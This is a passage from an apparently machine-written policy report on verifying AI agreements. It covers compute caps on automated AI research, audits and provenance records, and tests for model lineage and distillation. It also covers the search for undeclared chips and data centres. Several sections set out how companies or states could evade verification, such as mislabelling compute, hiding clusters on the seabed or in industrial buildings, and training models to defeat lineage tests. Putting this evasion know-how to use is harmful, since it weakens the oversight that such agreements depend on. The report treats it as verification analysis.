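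IFP, a think tank, proposes a conditional limit, in which companies shift resources away from automated AI research only if that research crosses a threshold for severe risk. A deployment lag would instead require researchers to work with models at least several months old. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) judges a compute cap to be about as good as a lag or slightly better, and considers a combination ideal. The cap would slow research immediately, while the lag would do more in the long term.

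Choosing a lag would not remove the need for compute logs. Lifland points out that auditors would still have to account for all the compute to confirm that no internal job was running a restricted model.

### How reliable the disclosures would be

Dean and Larsen consider their basic method too weak to verify a slowdown. Once a cap starts to cost companies money and slow their progress, they have a strong incentive to get around it, and the method relies heavily on records and labels that the companies produce. Dean and Larsen worry most that companies will do research on outside compute or label capabilities work as something else. Either can happen without an outright lie. For example, staff who are short of research compute may choose the more convenient label whenever they have a choice.

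Dean and Larsen argue that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6% even when companies try hard to cheat. This is an estimate that no red team has tested. If it means 6% of all compute, a company with 100,000 chips could misuse about 6,000 of them, slightly more than the gap in the earlier example. A company that reported using 15% of its compute for research might really be using 21%, which is 40% more than the cap allows.

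An error of that size may be tolerable for a cap that cuts research compute by three-quarters, because most of the cut would still happen. It would be a serious problem for a training cap, since 6,000 H100s could reach 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in about seven weeks. A rival close behind might also find a 40% excess hard to accept.

Dean and Larsen want false reporting in the disclosures to carry legal penalties. They would start by including the disclosures in the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish. Fines for false statements about the frameworks are capped at $1 million per violation, which is very little for companies of this size. Dean and Larsen would prefer to move the figures into financial disclosures or have regulations require them directly. Personal liability would give chief executives and boards a reason to check their staff's figures before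 signing them, but it would do less to deter executives who meant to deceive.

### What counts as capabilities research

Under the proposal, any work that improves capabilities counts towards the cap, even if it also makes models safer. Dean and Larsen admit they cannot define the category precisely. They think the exact boundary matters little as long as nobody can use the other categories to make large gains in capability.

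Suppose a safety team trains a model to follow instructions more reliably. The model becomes both safer and more useful, so the work counts as capabilities research under the cap. The team then has to compete for compute with every group trying to make the model smarter, and a company might well favour the groups that bring in more money. The cap could reduce some of the safety research it is supposed to make time for. But exempting mixed work would be worse, because a developer can find a safety benefit in almost any experiment.

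Tests are harder to classify because their purpose may become clear only afterwards. A company might test whether a model can break into computers before deciding whether to release it. Researchers could use the same scores to choose between two training methods, and the log entry would be identical. Links between jobs would not reveal the purpose if someone read the scores and made the decision in a meeting.

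Customer work can also hide research. An outside firm could pay for access to a model, have it design training experiments and pass the best ideas back to the developer. Lifland mentions this route, and also that a company might use a competitor's models for its own research. The log records whether customers' conversations feed into training, so it could be used to detect a developer that trained on the answers, but not one that received an idea for a new algorithm in a short email.

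Efficiency improvements may be the most common difficult case. If engineers halve the cost of running a model, customers benefit, but training by trial and error also becomes cheaper. A rule that covers any positive effect on capabilities would, if read literally, include a lot of ordinary engineering.

Auditors would probably have to handle these cases as tax authorities do, by publishing rulings on examples. Otherwise two companies could both report 15% and mean different things.

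### Who would check the logs

Some of the auditors may soon be in place. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement with President Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, says it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, is more critical and summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

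The accord originally had no deadlines. In December, the companies agreed to form internal safety teams, hire external auditors and announce plans for technical safety controls by the end of the month. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have held a board committee meeting to review compliance. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work, as Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. None of the dated commitments mentions compute, so a company could meet them all without showing an auditor any logs of its compute use.

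The accord also does not say who may act as an auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, notes that it sets no qualifications, does not define independence and has no rules on conflicts of interest. A company could hire the firm that helped design its controls, or agree on a scope that leaves out the main risks. Desai runs an audit firm and would benefit from rules that favour accredited auditors. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026) argues that such rules would stop careless competitors from undercutting careful ones, but it was also written by an auditor who would benefit from them. Their point is still a good one, and it applies especially to compute disclosures, where much depends on how the auditor classifies borderline work.

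Evaluators who work inside a company are better placed to judge such cases because they can ask the people who ran the jobs. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six staff of METR, a non-profit evaluator, access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions.

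OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication delays.

These limits on publication are reasonable for protecting trade secrets, but they can seriously weaken commitments between rivals. If OpenAI slowed its research on the understanding that Anthropic would too, it would want to know Anthropic's research share promptly and in full. A two-month delay could use up much of the time it had to respond. The companies could avoid this by agreeing in advance never to redact or delay a few figures, such as the research share and the estimated error.

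Readers of an audit also need to know how thorough it was. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels for this purpose. The lowest covers audits of particular systems over a limited period, and the highest means continuous verification that can withstand deliberate deception. In their view, the field is not yet technically ready for the higher levels. A disclosure based mainly on a company's own labels would belong near the bottom of this scale. An agreement between the United States and China would need the highest level, at which auditors assume that the company and its government may be working together to mislead them.

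### Logging duties in law

The EU's AI Act requires logs, but mostly of how AI systems operate rather than how developers use compute. High-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, must automatically record events so that people can trace what a system did and spot risks. These logs will not show how a developer divided its chips between research and customers. The companies that supply and use the systems must keep the logs for at least six months, but the Act doesn't require hash chains or published roots. An amendment in July 2026 postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

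Since 2 August 2025, the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models have required developers to document how much compute they used to train a new model and to give the figure to the EU's AI Office on request. Developers must also notify the European Commission within two weeks if a model's training compute passes 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, the threshold for extra safety duties. The Commission has been able to enforce these requirements with fines since 2 August 2026. The rules cover the compute behind each model placed on the European market, but not failed experiments, models that a developer keeps to itself or the daily work of automated researchers.

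## Provenance records for data, models and outputs

A provenance record is a checkable account of where a single dataset, model or output came from and what people did to it. A log instead covers everything a system did over a period. For example, a compute log can show that a developer spent 40,000 chip-hours testing a model in March, but checking whether customers are using the same model in June requires a provenance record.

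### Data

A dataset manifest is a signed list of the files in a dataset, usually with each file's hash, source and licence. If the developer builds a Merkle tree from the hashes and publishes the root before training, it can later prove with a few hashes that a particular file was on the list.

An agreement may instead require proof that the developer left something out of the training data, such as papers on making viruses spread more easily. A Merkle tree can provide this if the developer sorts the hashes first. Suppose the forbidden file's hash begins 7f3a. The developer shows that two entries beginning 7f21 and 7f9c are next to each other in the list, where the forbidden hash would fall between them if it were included. The verifier has to confirm that the whole list is in order. The hashes must also be computed without the random numbers that protect log entries, so a verifier with the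 list can check whether it includes any document the verifier already has.

Hash matching finds only exact copies, so adding one space to a file would defeat it. *AIBoMGen* recounts that Stanford researchers found child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B, a public dataset. Hash matching suits cases like this because a developer could look up those exact files, but it is a poor way to keep a whole subject out of a model. A manifest also cannot show that the developer trained on the listed data and nothing else. Showing that requires the proofs of training described earlier.

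### Models

A developer can sign the hash of a model's weights so that anyone who receives the file can check who released it and that nobody has altered it. An AI bill of materials also lists what went into the model, such as the datasets, the starting model, the software and the settings. Most documentation today is weaker. On Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, for example, creators write their own descriptions by hand, and readers have to trust them.

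AIBoMGen, a prototype from Ghent University, has a neutral platform do the training and write the record:

1. An engineer uploads a dataset, a starting model and the training settings, but cannot run any other code on the platform.
2. The platform trains the model with an approved program inside an isolated container.
3. It hashes everything that went in and came out, and records the software environment.
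4. It signs a statement linking the inputs to the outputs, then produces and signs the bill of materials.
5. A verifier checks the signatures and compares the hash of any file it receives with the one in the record.

Producing the record took about 0.4 seconds, whether the training had lasted 13 seconds or 231. Larger files would take longer, because hashing reads every byte. Hashing a two-terabyte model at one gigabyte per second would take about 33 minutes, which is negligible compared with months of training.

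The restriction in the first step is a bigger obstacle. The prototype ran on one consumer graphics card and supports only simple classification and regression tasks in TensorFlow, a software library. Frontier developers write their own training code and keep changing it, and somebody would have to vet every change before the platform could run it. The platform also accepts poisoned data if the format is valid, so its signature shows which inputs were used but not whether they were sound.

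### Outputs

For images, video and other media, the main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include media organisations and AI companies. A C2PA content credential is a signed statement, attached to a file, about who or what created it and how people have edited it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that Leica built the system into a consumer camera in 2023 and that Adobe's software and some image generators now attach credentials.

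A signer can sign a false statement, so *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) goes too far in saying that the signature assures the accuracy of the information in the credential. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) finds only two security guarantees in the C2PA specifications. Software can detect tampering with the credential, and it can detect changes to the file outside an "exclusion range". Someone could alter the data inside that range, and the check would still pass.

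Removing a credential is much easier than forging one. Taking a screenshot, re-encoding the file, and most ways of uploading it all remove the credential. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* points out that deterring removal would mean treating any file without a credential as suspect, which makes sense only if honest people attach credentials to everything.

A watermark is a pattern hidden in the output, such as in an image's pixels or a text's choice of words. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) judges that watermarks withstand more editing than credentials. A watermark can also contain a pointer to the credential, so a platform can look up a credential that someone has removed. But a forger might make a real photograph look AI-generated by moving a watermark onto it from another file, though this is difficult.

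Neither method would help much to verify an agreement between AI developers, because a picture without a mark could have come from a camera, a declared model whose mark someone removed, or an undeclared model. The signed answers that Schnabl and colleagues designed are more useful, because a verifier can request them and treat a missing signature as a failure.

### From the tested model to the released one

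Suppose a developer tests a model in March and signs a statement that links the hash of its weights to the results. Before the release in June, engineers will almost certainly change something:

| Change after testing | Does the hash of the main weights change? | What the verifier needs |
|---|---|---|
| Compression to fewer bits per weight | Yes | The conversion program, and new tests |
| Fine-tuning (further training) | Yes | A record of the extra training, and new tests |
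| An adapter loaded beside the weights | No | The hash of every file the system loads |
| Tools such as web search or a command line | No | A signed list of tools, and tests that use them |
| A new system prompt | No | The hash of the prompt, and perhaps new tests |

Compression is the easiest change to trace. It is a short, fixed calculation, so the verifier can repeat it on the tested weights and should get the same file. The result still needs its own tests, since the compressed model Schnabl and colleagues used scored 7.5 percentage points lower than the original. Fine-tuning is harder to assess because the hash changes completely whether the developer has corrected the model's spelling or trained it to help with weapons.

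The last three changes are a bigger problem because the hash still matches. A model that could only describe a cyberattack during testing might be able to carry one out if given a command line. The system prompt, the instructions a developer places before every conversation, can also change behaviour a lot. To support the tested-model promise, a record therefore has to cover the whole deployed system, including its safety filters. Companies edit prompts and tools so often that an exact match would soon fail, so the parties would have to agree which changes require new tests and which only need an entry in the record.

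Alimoğlu (2026) ran into this problem in *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* while building provenance records for an AI workflow, a chain of steps in which models and tools pass results to one another. In an early run, the software that called the model silently picked up settings from the computer it ran on. Two honest answers to the same question then differed by 0.95, above the limit of 0.608 eventually set for a match. Alimoğlu fixed this by recording the system prompt, and also recorded the exact model version because providers can point a general name such as "sonnet" at a newer model. But a provider could still change the weights behind the exact name without telling anyone.

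His system hashes the input, output and context of each step. A challenger can later repeat a step several times and check whether the recorded output is close enough in meaning to the new ones. The check accepted 44 of 45 honest repeats and rejected 104 of 105 answers taken from other questions, but it also accepted 27 of 29 fabricated answers to the right question. Setting a separate similarity threshold for each step caught 19 of the 29. The experiment was small. The check can accept plausible fakes because it compares meanings. A verifier who has the weights and the sampling seed can use a much stricter test, such as DiFR.

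### Testing whether two models are related

When a model has no provenance record, or the verifier doubts the record, the model's behaviour may still show which model it was derived from. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) looks for shared mistakes, roughly as a teacher who suspects copying would. It gives the original model thousands of multiple-choice questions, keeps 40 that the model consistently and confidently gets wrong in a way that an unrelated model seldom does, and puts those 40 to the suspect model. In one example, a fine-tuned relative gave the same answer as the original on 39 of the 40 questions, and an unrelated model did so on 10.

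The evaluation of Stemma covered 770 pairs drawn from 56 public models, including fine-tuned, merged and compressed versions. With the false-positive rate held at 1%, Stemma identified 87.8% of the related pairs. In a second set, where the suspect models ran with different system prompts and settings, it identified 93.5%.

These are good results, but a 1% false positive rate is high for screening. Suppose an inspector checks 1,000 models, ten of which descend from a restricted one. The test would find about nine of the ten and wrongly flag about ten others, so more than half of the flagged models would be false positives. Zhang and colleagues warn against using Stemma as the sole basis for enforcement. They also assumed that nobody was trying to evade it. The questions came from a public set, so a government could train a copied model to answer them differently.

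Error rates also depend heavily on how the tester prompts the models. *Witness Overlap* (2026), which studies how to tell parent from child within a model family, screened 176 models with an older method called Model Provenance Testing, which found 146 of 160 related pairs and made one false match in 2,400. When Zhang and colleagues tried the method on their own pairs, it found only 19% of the related ones at a 1% false-positive rate, probably because the original and suspect models often received prompts in different formats. When every model received plain text, the older method ranked the pairs slightly better than Stemma did.

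*Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) criticises most lineage tests for not guaranteeing a limit on false accusations. It describes a method that returns a short list of possible ancestors with a chosen confidence level. With two real relatives among 50 candidates, the list included both 96% of the time and averaged 2.1 names.

A record of training order can make these tests stronger. A model's memory of its training data fades, an effect that Choi and colleagues also used, so a copy should have traces of the order of the original's training examples. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) presents a test for these traces. Because the developer shuffles the examples at random, it can use its record of their order to calculate how likely an unrelated model would be to show the same pattern by chance. It can therefore establish that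 a model is a copy with a known error rate.

Lineage tests do not show, however, that a deployed model is the same one that was tested. They are designed to recognise a model despite later changes, so a version fine-tuned to be dangerous would still pass as related to the safe one.

### The distillation disputes

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the answers of another, the teacher. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. As with the secretly written training data described earlier, the student can gain abilities from compute that its transcript leaves out. Distillation is also hard to trace because the student's developer doesn't need the teacher's weights.

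In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, an average of fewer than 700 per account. In July, US officials said Moonshot had distilled American models, including Claude Fable 5, to build its new Kimi K3.

According to Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, AI experts objected that the officials had given no evidence and that a model's output is not copyrighted. Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, pointed out that Fable 5 became public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, and joked that training a frontier model in 15 days would be a world record. The timing counts against the idea that Moonshot built K3 mainly from Fable's answers, but a short final round of training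 on them could fit into two weeks.

The US government repeated the accusation in September and widened it to six companies, in a joint advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) on "industrial-scale" distillation. The advisory lists many allegedly copied models but includes little that an outsider could check, and some of its dates conflict. It places DeepSeek's distillation for its R1 and V3 models between late 2024 and mid-2025, yet its list of sources includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. At the end of September 2026, OpenAI made its own accusation against Moonshot, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

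A neutral test would help, and the most relevant one is in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, 2026). One of the researchers works at OpenAI, which also helped fund the work. The test compares the suspected student with an earlier version of itself and checks which candidate teacher's answers have become more predictable to it. It picked the right teacher for all 19 students the researchers trained and for seven public models known to have learned from DeepSeek's R1. In one small student, the trace was detectable after only 32 examples.

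Those tests assumed that one of the candidates was the teacher. Deciding whether any distillation had happened was much harder. A cut-off that was right 85.5% of the time on the researchers' own student models was right only 53.6% of the time on the public ones, little better than chance. Recalibrating it on other students of R1 raised its accuracy to 92.9%, but an investigator seldom has a set of confirmed students of the same teacher.

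The method also requires the teacher's reasoning, the text a model writes before its answer. When Rawat and colleagues used only R1's final answers, the success rate fell to zero. Developers of closed models usually show users at most a summary of the reasoning, partly to prevent distillation. Anthropic could run the test privately with Claude's full reasoning, but publishing that reasoning so that others could check the result would give rivals more to train on.

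Even a reliable test might not identify a clear culprit. Rawat and colleagues found signs that R1 had learned from OpenAI's o1, and that Alibaba's QwQ-32B had learned from R1. When they tested OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS, the best matches were R1 and an early version of QwQ. They consider that result highly uncertain because they had no suitable earlier version for comparison and all of these models may descend from o1.

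Account records are better evidence of who queried a model than of who trained on its answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes resellers who save their customers' conversations with American models, often without permission, and sell them to AI developers. Other developers secretly passed their own users' requests to Claude and kept the replies. In *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, Martindale (2026) considers bought conversations harder to stop than direct attacks. A developer that buys conversations in bulk may not know which model wrote the replies.

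One proposed defence would interfere with verification. The US agencies advise companies to subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. A verifier who tried to reproduce those answers by running the model as tested would find mismatches that look like cheating. The company would have to tell the verifier about the practice in advance and log every altered answer.

The most direct evidence would be a signed manifest of the student model's training data, listing a source for every file. Moonshot is not obliged to produce one, and doing so would reveal valuable information to the companies accusing it. Martindale reports that Beijing has threatened countermeasures if Washington tries to constrain Chinese models.

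### Making records compulsory

Provenance records bind the parties that sign them. If a developer signs a manifest that leaves out conversations it bought, and an inspector later finds them, the developer cannot easily pass off the omission as a misunderstanding. But in a voluntary system, a cheat can simply sign nothing. A missing record isn't evidence of wrongdoing, since most models today don't have one.

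An agreement could change this by allowing declared data centres to load only models with valid records. Inspectors would treat any other model they found there as a violation, and attested software could block it from loading. Small experiments would need an exemption or fast registration, because researchers create new models all the time. The rule would have no effect on models running on chips the verifier doesn't know about.

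## Chips and data centres nobody has declared

A government could break an AI agreement by running forbidden training in a data centre it has not declared. Inspectors could seal the declared buildings, tap their cables and rerun their jobs without detecting it. A chip registry might show that some chips were missing, but the other devices described so far work only on chips the verifier has already found.

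Koopmanschap and Barten divide the enforcement of an AI agreement into three tasks: preventing violations in monitored facilities, making sure that new chips go to those facilities, and finding existing chips that nobody has declared. They conclude that finding undeclared chips is the first task to become impossible as the compute needed for a violation shrinks. It also has no fallback, because nobody can shut down a data centre they haven't found. The other two tasks have crude fallbacks. If monitoring fails, inspectors can cut the power to a facility, and if tracking fails, governments can halt production at the few factories that make AI chips.

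### How many chips are unaccounted for

Koopmanschap and Barten report that 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips have a known corporate owner. Of the remaining 4.5 million, about 1.1 million belong to Chinese companies and 3.4 million to a mixture of smaller firms and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these too, leaving roughly a million, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. That limit is still worrying, because a million H100s could perform 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in about seven hours.

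Even the 15.7 million figure is uncertain. It comes from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, which estimates each company's share from sales figures, company statements and analysts' reports. Nobody checked serial numbers. Owners may also keep their chips anywhere, and public research has located facilities that house only about 15% of them.

Because of smuggling, records of who owns chips can be far from accurate. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found the equivalent of only about 86,000 when it counted those at the company's sites. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which includes this case, estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI compute. The plausible range is 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because nobody knows what fraction of smuggling is detected.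 Dealers sold many of these chips on a fairly open grey market, so the chips are not evidence of a secret government cluster, though a government could have bought plenty of them to build one.

### How small a site has to be to disappear

A data centre is easiest to recognise from outside by its cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten compare three sizes:

| H100-equivalents | Continuous power | Cooling equipment | Similar-looking buildings |
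|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Few of the same size |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Almost any commercial building |

The largest of these sites needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor space, and very few buildings that small have a cooling tower. The smallest fits in a 12-metre shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that unconcealed sites with at least about 10,000 H100-equivalents are mostly detectable, and that smaller ones are much harder to detect.

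The evidence for this cut-off is thin. It comes from one public experiment, in which Joshua Clymer's image classifier recognised every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones. The largest of the four drew 3.2 MW, so the experiment didn't test any sites between 3.2 and 10 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that a more determined search might find smaller sites, and that intelligence agencies may have methods they don't publish.

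Concealment makes detection harder at every size. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the upper end would be difficult to hide. They consider this the least investigated part of their analysis. They also leave out legal and political obstacles, and how the United States and China would check each other's searches.

In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) examined a hypothetical data centre hidden on the seabed, with 100,000 H100-equivalents in 75 to 100 sealed pods about 35 metres down. In most coastal waters, currents would disperse the heat enough that satellites probably couldn't detect it. Underwater microphones would have to be within roughly 5 to 20 km to detect the pods, usually inside the country's territorial waters, and the hum of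 the pods' transformers would resemble that of ships or wind farms.

Construction and repairs would be much easier to notice. Only about 60 ships lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay the power cables such a site needs. Other countries can track these ships. Large training runs also break down often. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected faults interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days. At the same rate per chip, a run on 100,000 chips would stop about every half hour, and many repairs involve someone unplugging or cleaning a part. Teague and colleagues therefore think that a cheat would do better with a mine or an ordinary-looking industrial building.

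An undeclared cluster might be even easier to hide inside a declared data centre, which already has a reason to use a lot of power and give off heat. Nuclear inspectors check a facility's design, and Baker and colleagues suggest doing the same for data centres to look for hidden rooms that could hold such a cluster.

More efficient chips also make undeclared data centres harder to find. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that computing per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year. If this continues for five years, a site doing the work of 10,000 H100s will need about 1 MW of power instead of 10 MW, and no more cooling than a hospital.

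### Searching with and without consent

Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, sort ten methods by whose agreement they require, and suggest how a cheat might defeat each one:

| Method | Whose consent? | How a cheat might respond |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite and aerial images | None | Build underground or pump the heat into a large body of water |
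| Whistleblowers | None | Keep the staff small and closely guarded |
| Energy monitoring | None | Put the data centre in a power plant |
| Customs data | None | Make chips at home or use old ones |
| Financial intelligence | None | Buy through shell companies |
| Inspections of data centres, chip factories and developers | The inspected country | Hide equipment or alter logs |
| Location tracking and reports from chips | The main chip-making countries | Modify the chips or fake their location |

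Some of the methods in the first five rows need more cooperation than the table shows. Aircraft need permission to enter a country's airspace. Electricity records belong to utilities, so a foreign government would have to steal them or persuade the country to share them. A government hiding a data centre could also avoid the grid. Scher and Thiergart point out that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW, which is within the range of the reactors on some aircraft carriers.

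Electricity records also produce many false leads. Cryptocurrency mines, aluminium smelters and paper mills all draw power as steadily as data centres do, and the United States alone has at least 137 cryptocurrency mines. Ansari found no published false-positive rate for detecting AI training from power use.

Customs records can reveal chip diversion even if no one reports it. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, but it doesn't show where they were installed.

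Methods that need no consent are therefore best for identifying suspicious sites. Confirming a suspicion usually means going inside, where racks of servers are unmistakable. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) raises the possibility of inspecting every aluminium smelter to make sure none has become a data centre. An agreement would need to guarantee short-notice visits from the start, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does, because a government with something to hide would refuse them later.

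Whistleblowers can reveal activity that satellites cannot detect, and financial rewards may encourage them to come forward. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays people who report financial crimes 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties. Three people shared $83 million for revealing that Merrill Lynch had misused its customers' money. But a government running a secret project could cut its staff off from foreigners entirely. Wasil and colleagues suggest regular face-to-face interviews with employees, but these would again require the government's consent, and inspectors could interview only people whose names they had.

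### How quickly a hidden site could break the rules

Satellites can reliably find hidden sites down to about 10,000 H100s, the size of the cluster in the earlier example. A site that size would perform 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in about a month and 10<sup>24</sup> in 2.9 days.

How much this matters depends on the threshold, and the proposed thresholds differ by a factor of a thousand. Koopmanschap and Barten found four proposals that give numbers, all from 2025: the agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*.

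| Proposal | Forbidden | Licensed or monitored | Time for 10,000 hidden H100s to reach the forbidden total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, or more than 16 H100s together | 2.9 days |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | None given | 29 days |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, or 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP/s | 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, or 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s | 7.9 years |
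| *Keep the Future Human* | 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, or 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP/s | 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, or 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s | 7.9 years |

A high threshold is much easier to verify. The speed limit in *A Narrow Path* corresponds to about 10,000 H100s, so a site large enough to break it should also be large enough for satellites to find, unless someone has concealed it. Scher and colleagues chose a low threshold because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs, and because fairly small training runs already produce capable models, such as DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.

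The proposal's low threshold leaves little time to find hidden chips. It would require monitoring of every cluster above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the agreement's first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100, and the rest within two years. These deadlines closely match how long clusters of each size would take to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP at full speed. After the first day, satellites would be of little use because the remaining clusters would be too small for them to detect. Investigators would have to rely on sales records, interviews and visits, and they would have only ten days to find sites with a thousand chips.

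### Why a fixed threshold gets weaker

A compute threshold becomes less effective as algorithms and training data improve, so negotiators need to know how fast they improve. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, compares three well-known estimates, which imply that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls by a factor of about three or four each year.

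Those estimates agree, but Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that they rest on limited data and doubtful statistical assumptions, and that changing some of these could move an estimate by almost a factor of ten. Other methods give very different answers. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* estimates a factor of about 1.6 a year when the data and model size stay the same. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looks instead at the least compute that any model has used to match an existing capability.

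| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Time until 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP does the work of 10<sup>25</sup> |
|---|---|
| 1.6 times (Gundlach) | 4.9 years |
| 3 times (the most common estimate) | 2.1 years |
| 60 times (MIRI) | 7 months |

These methods measure partly different things. Gundlach's figure leaves out improvements in data, which Epoch AI thinks may account for most of the progress. MIRI's question is closer to the verifier's, because a hidden project would probably try to reproduce something others had already built. But MIRI reached 60 by assigning subjective weights to different levels of capability, and different weights could easily change the number. A sensible agreement would plan for a factor of three and include a way to lower its thresholds quickly.

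Lowering thresholds has limits too. If the compute needed falls threefold each year, the limit of 16 H100s proposed by Scher and colleagues would have to drop to about five after one year, and to a single chip after two and a half, to give the same protection. Ordinary consumer computers would eventually be powerful enough, and Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could or should monitor those. Koopmanschap and Barten exclude consumer chips from their analysis. Low-communication training adds to the difficulty because it lets several small sites work on one model.

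A hidden site could also start from a copy of a finished model and improve it with further training, which takes far less compute than training one from nothing. Scher and colleagues would forbid additional training above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. A hundred H100s, which fit in that shipping container, would reach this limit in a month. Using more compute when running a model can also improve its answers without changing its weights, so no limit on training would apply.

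Scher and colleagues would try to stop the decline by banning research that makes general AI models more capable. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, few enough to interview. Inspectors would also check that permitted training runs used only approved methods, since an unfamiliar algorithm would be evidence of forbidden research. Such a ban would heavily restrict science, and counting researchers is less useful once AI can do the research. Scher and colleagues warn that an agreement would then have to control the use of models as well as their training. The operators of a hidden site could break such a rule by running a copied model, without training one.

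### What else a secret project has to hide

The best reply is that a cheat has to conceal more than a building. People have to buy the chips, install the cooling, repair the servers and run the experiments. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, which considers whether a company could automate AI research in secret, notes that leaks become more likely as more people know.

Suppose 500 people know about a hidden site, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of reporting it in a given year. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it within a year is 39%, which is more than the one-third needed to deter cheating in the earlier worked example. If only 50 people know, the chance falls to 5%. A project that used AI for most of its research could employ fewer people, so a report may become less likely as the research becomes more dangerous.

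The report also has to come in time. During the month it takes 10,000 H100s to reach 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, the chance that any of 500 people leaks is only about 4%. The verifier has a better chance of a warning during the longer period when the cheat is acquiring chips and building the site, unless the site was finished before the agreement began.

Tracking new chips from the factory would at least stop a hidden stock from growing. A site that started with 10,000 chips would have about 7,700 after five years if 5% failed each year and the owner couldn't replace them. But if the compute needed for a given capability fell by two-thirds each year, the site would still become more dangerous.

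A model trained in breach of an agreement is harder to hide if its developer wants to profit from it. A company that sold access to the model would reveal it, and without customers the company might lack the feedback it needs to improve the model. A government, however, could reserve the model for weapons research or cyberattacks, and other countries might not learn of it until after it had caused harm.

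Scher and colleagues think that governments probably don't have large secret data centres yet, but may build them as they come to see AI as strategically important. If this is right, countries should start counting chips and sharing the locations of large data centres before they negotiate limits, while there is still little to hide.

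## Combining the mechanisms into an agreement

No device described so far can verify an AI agreement by itself, so most detailed proposals combine several. Suppose a state diverts part of a declared data centre to forbidden training, and that network taps have a 40% chance of exposing this in time, power sensors 30% and whistleblowers 20%. If the three fail independently, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 34%. The chance that at least one exposes it in time is therefore about 66%, twice the chance needed for deterrence in the earlier worked example.

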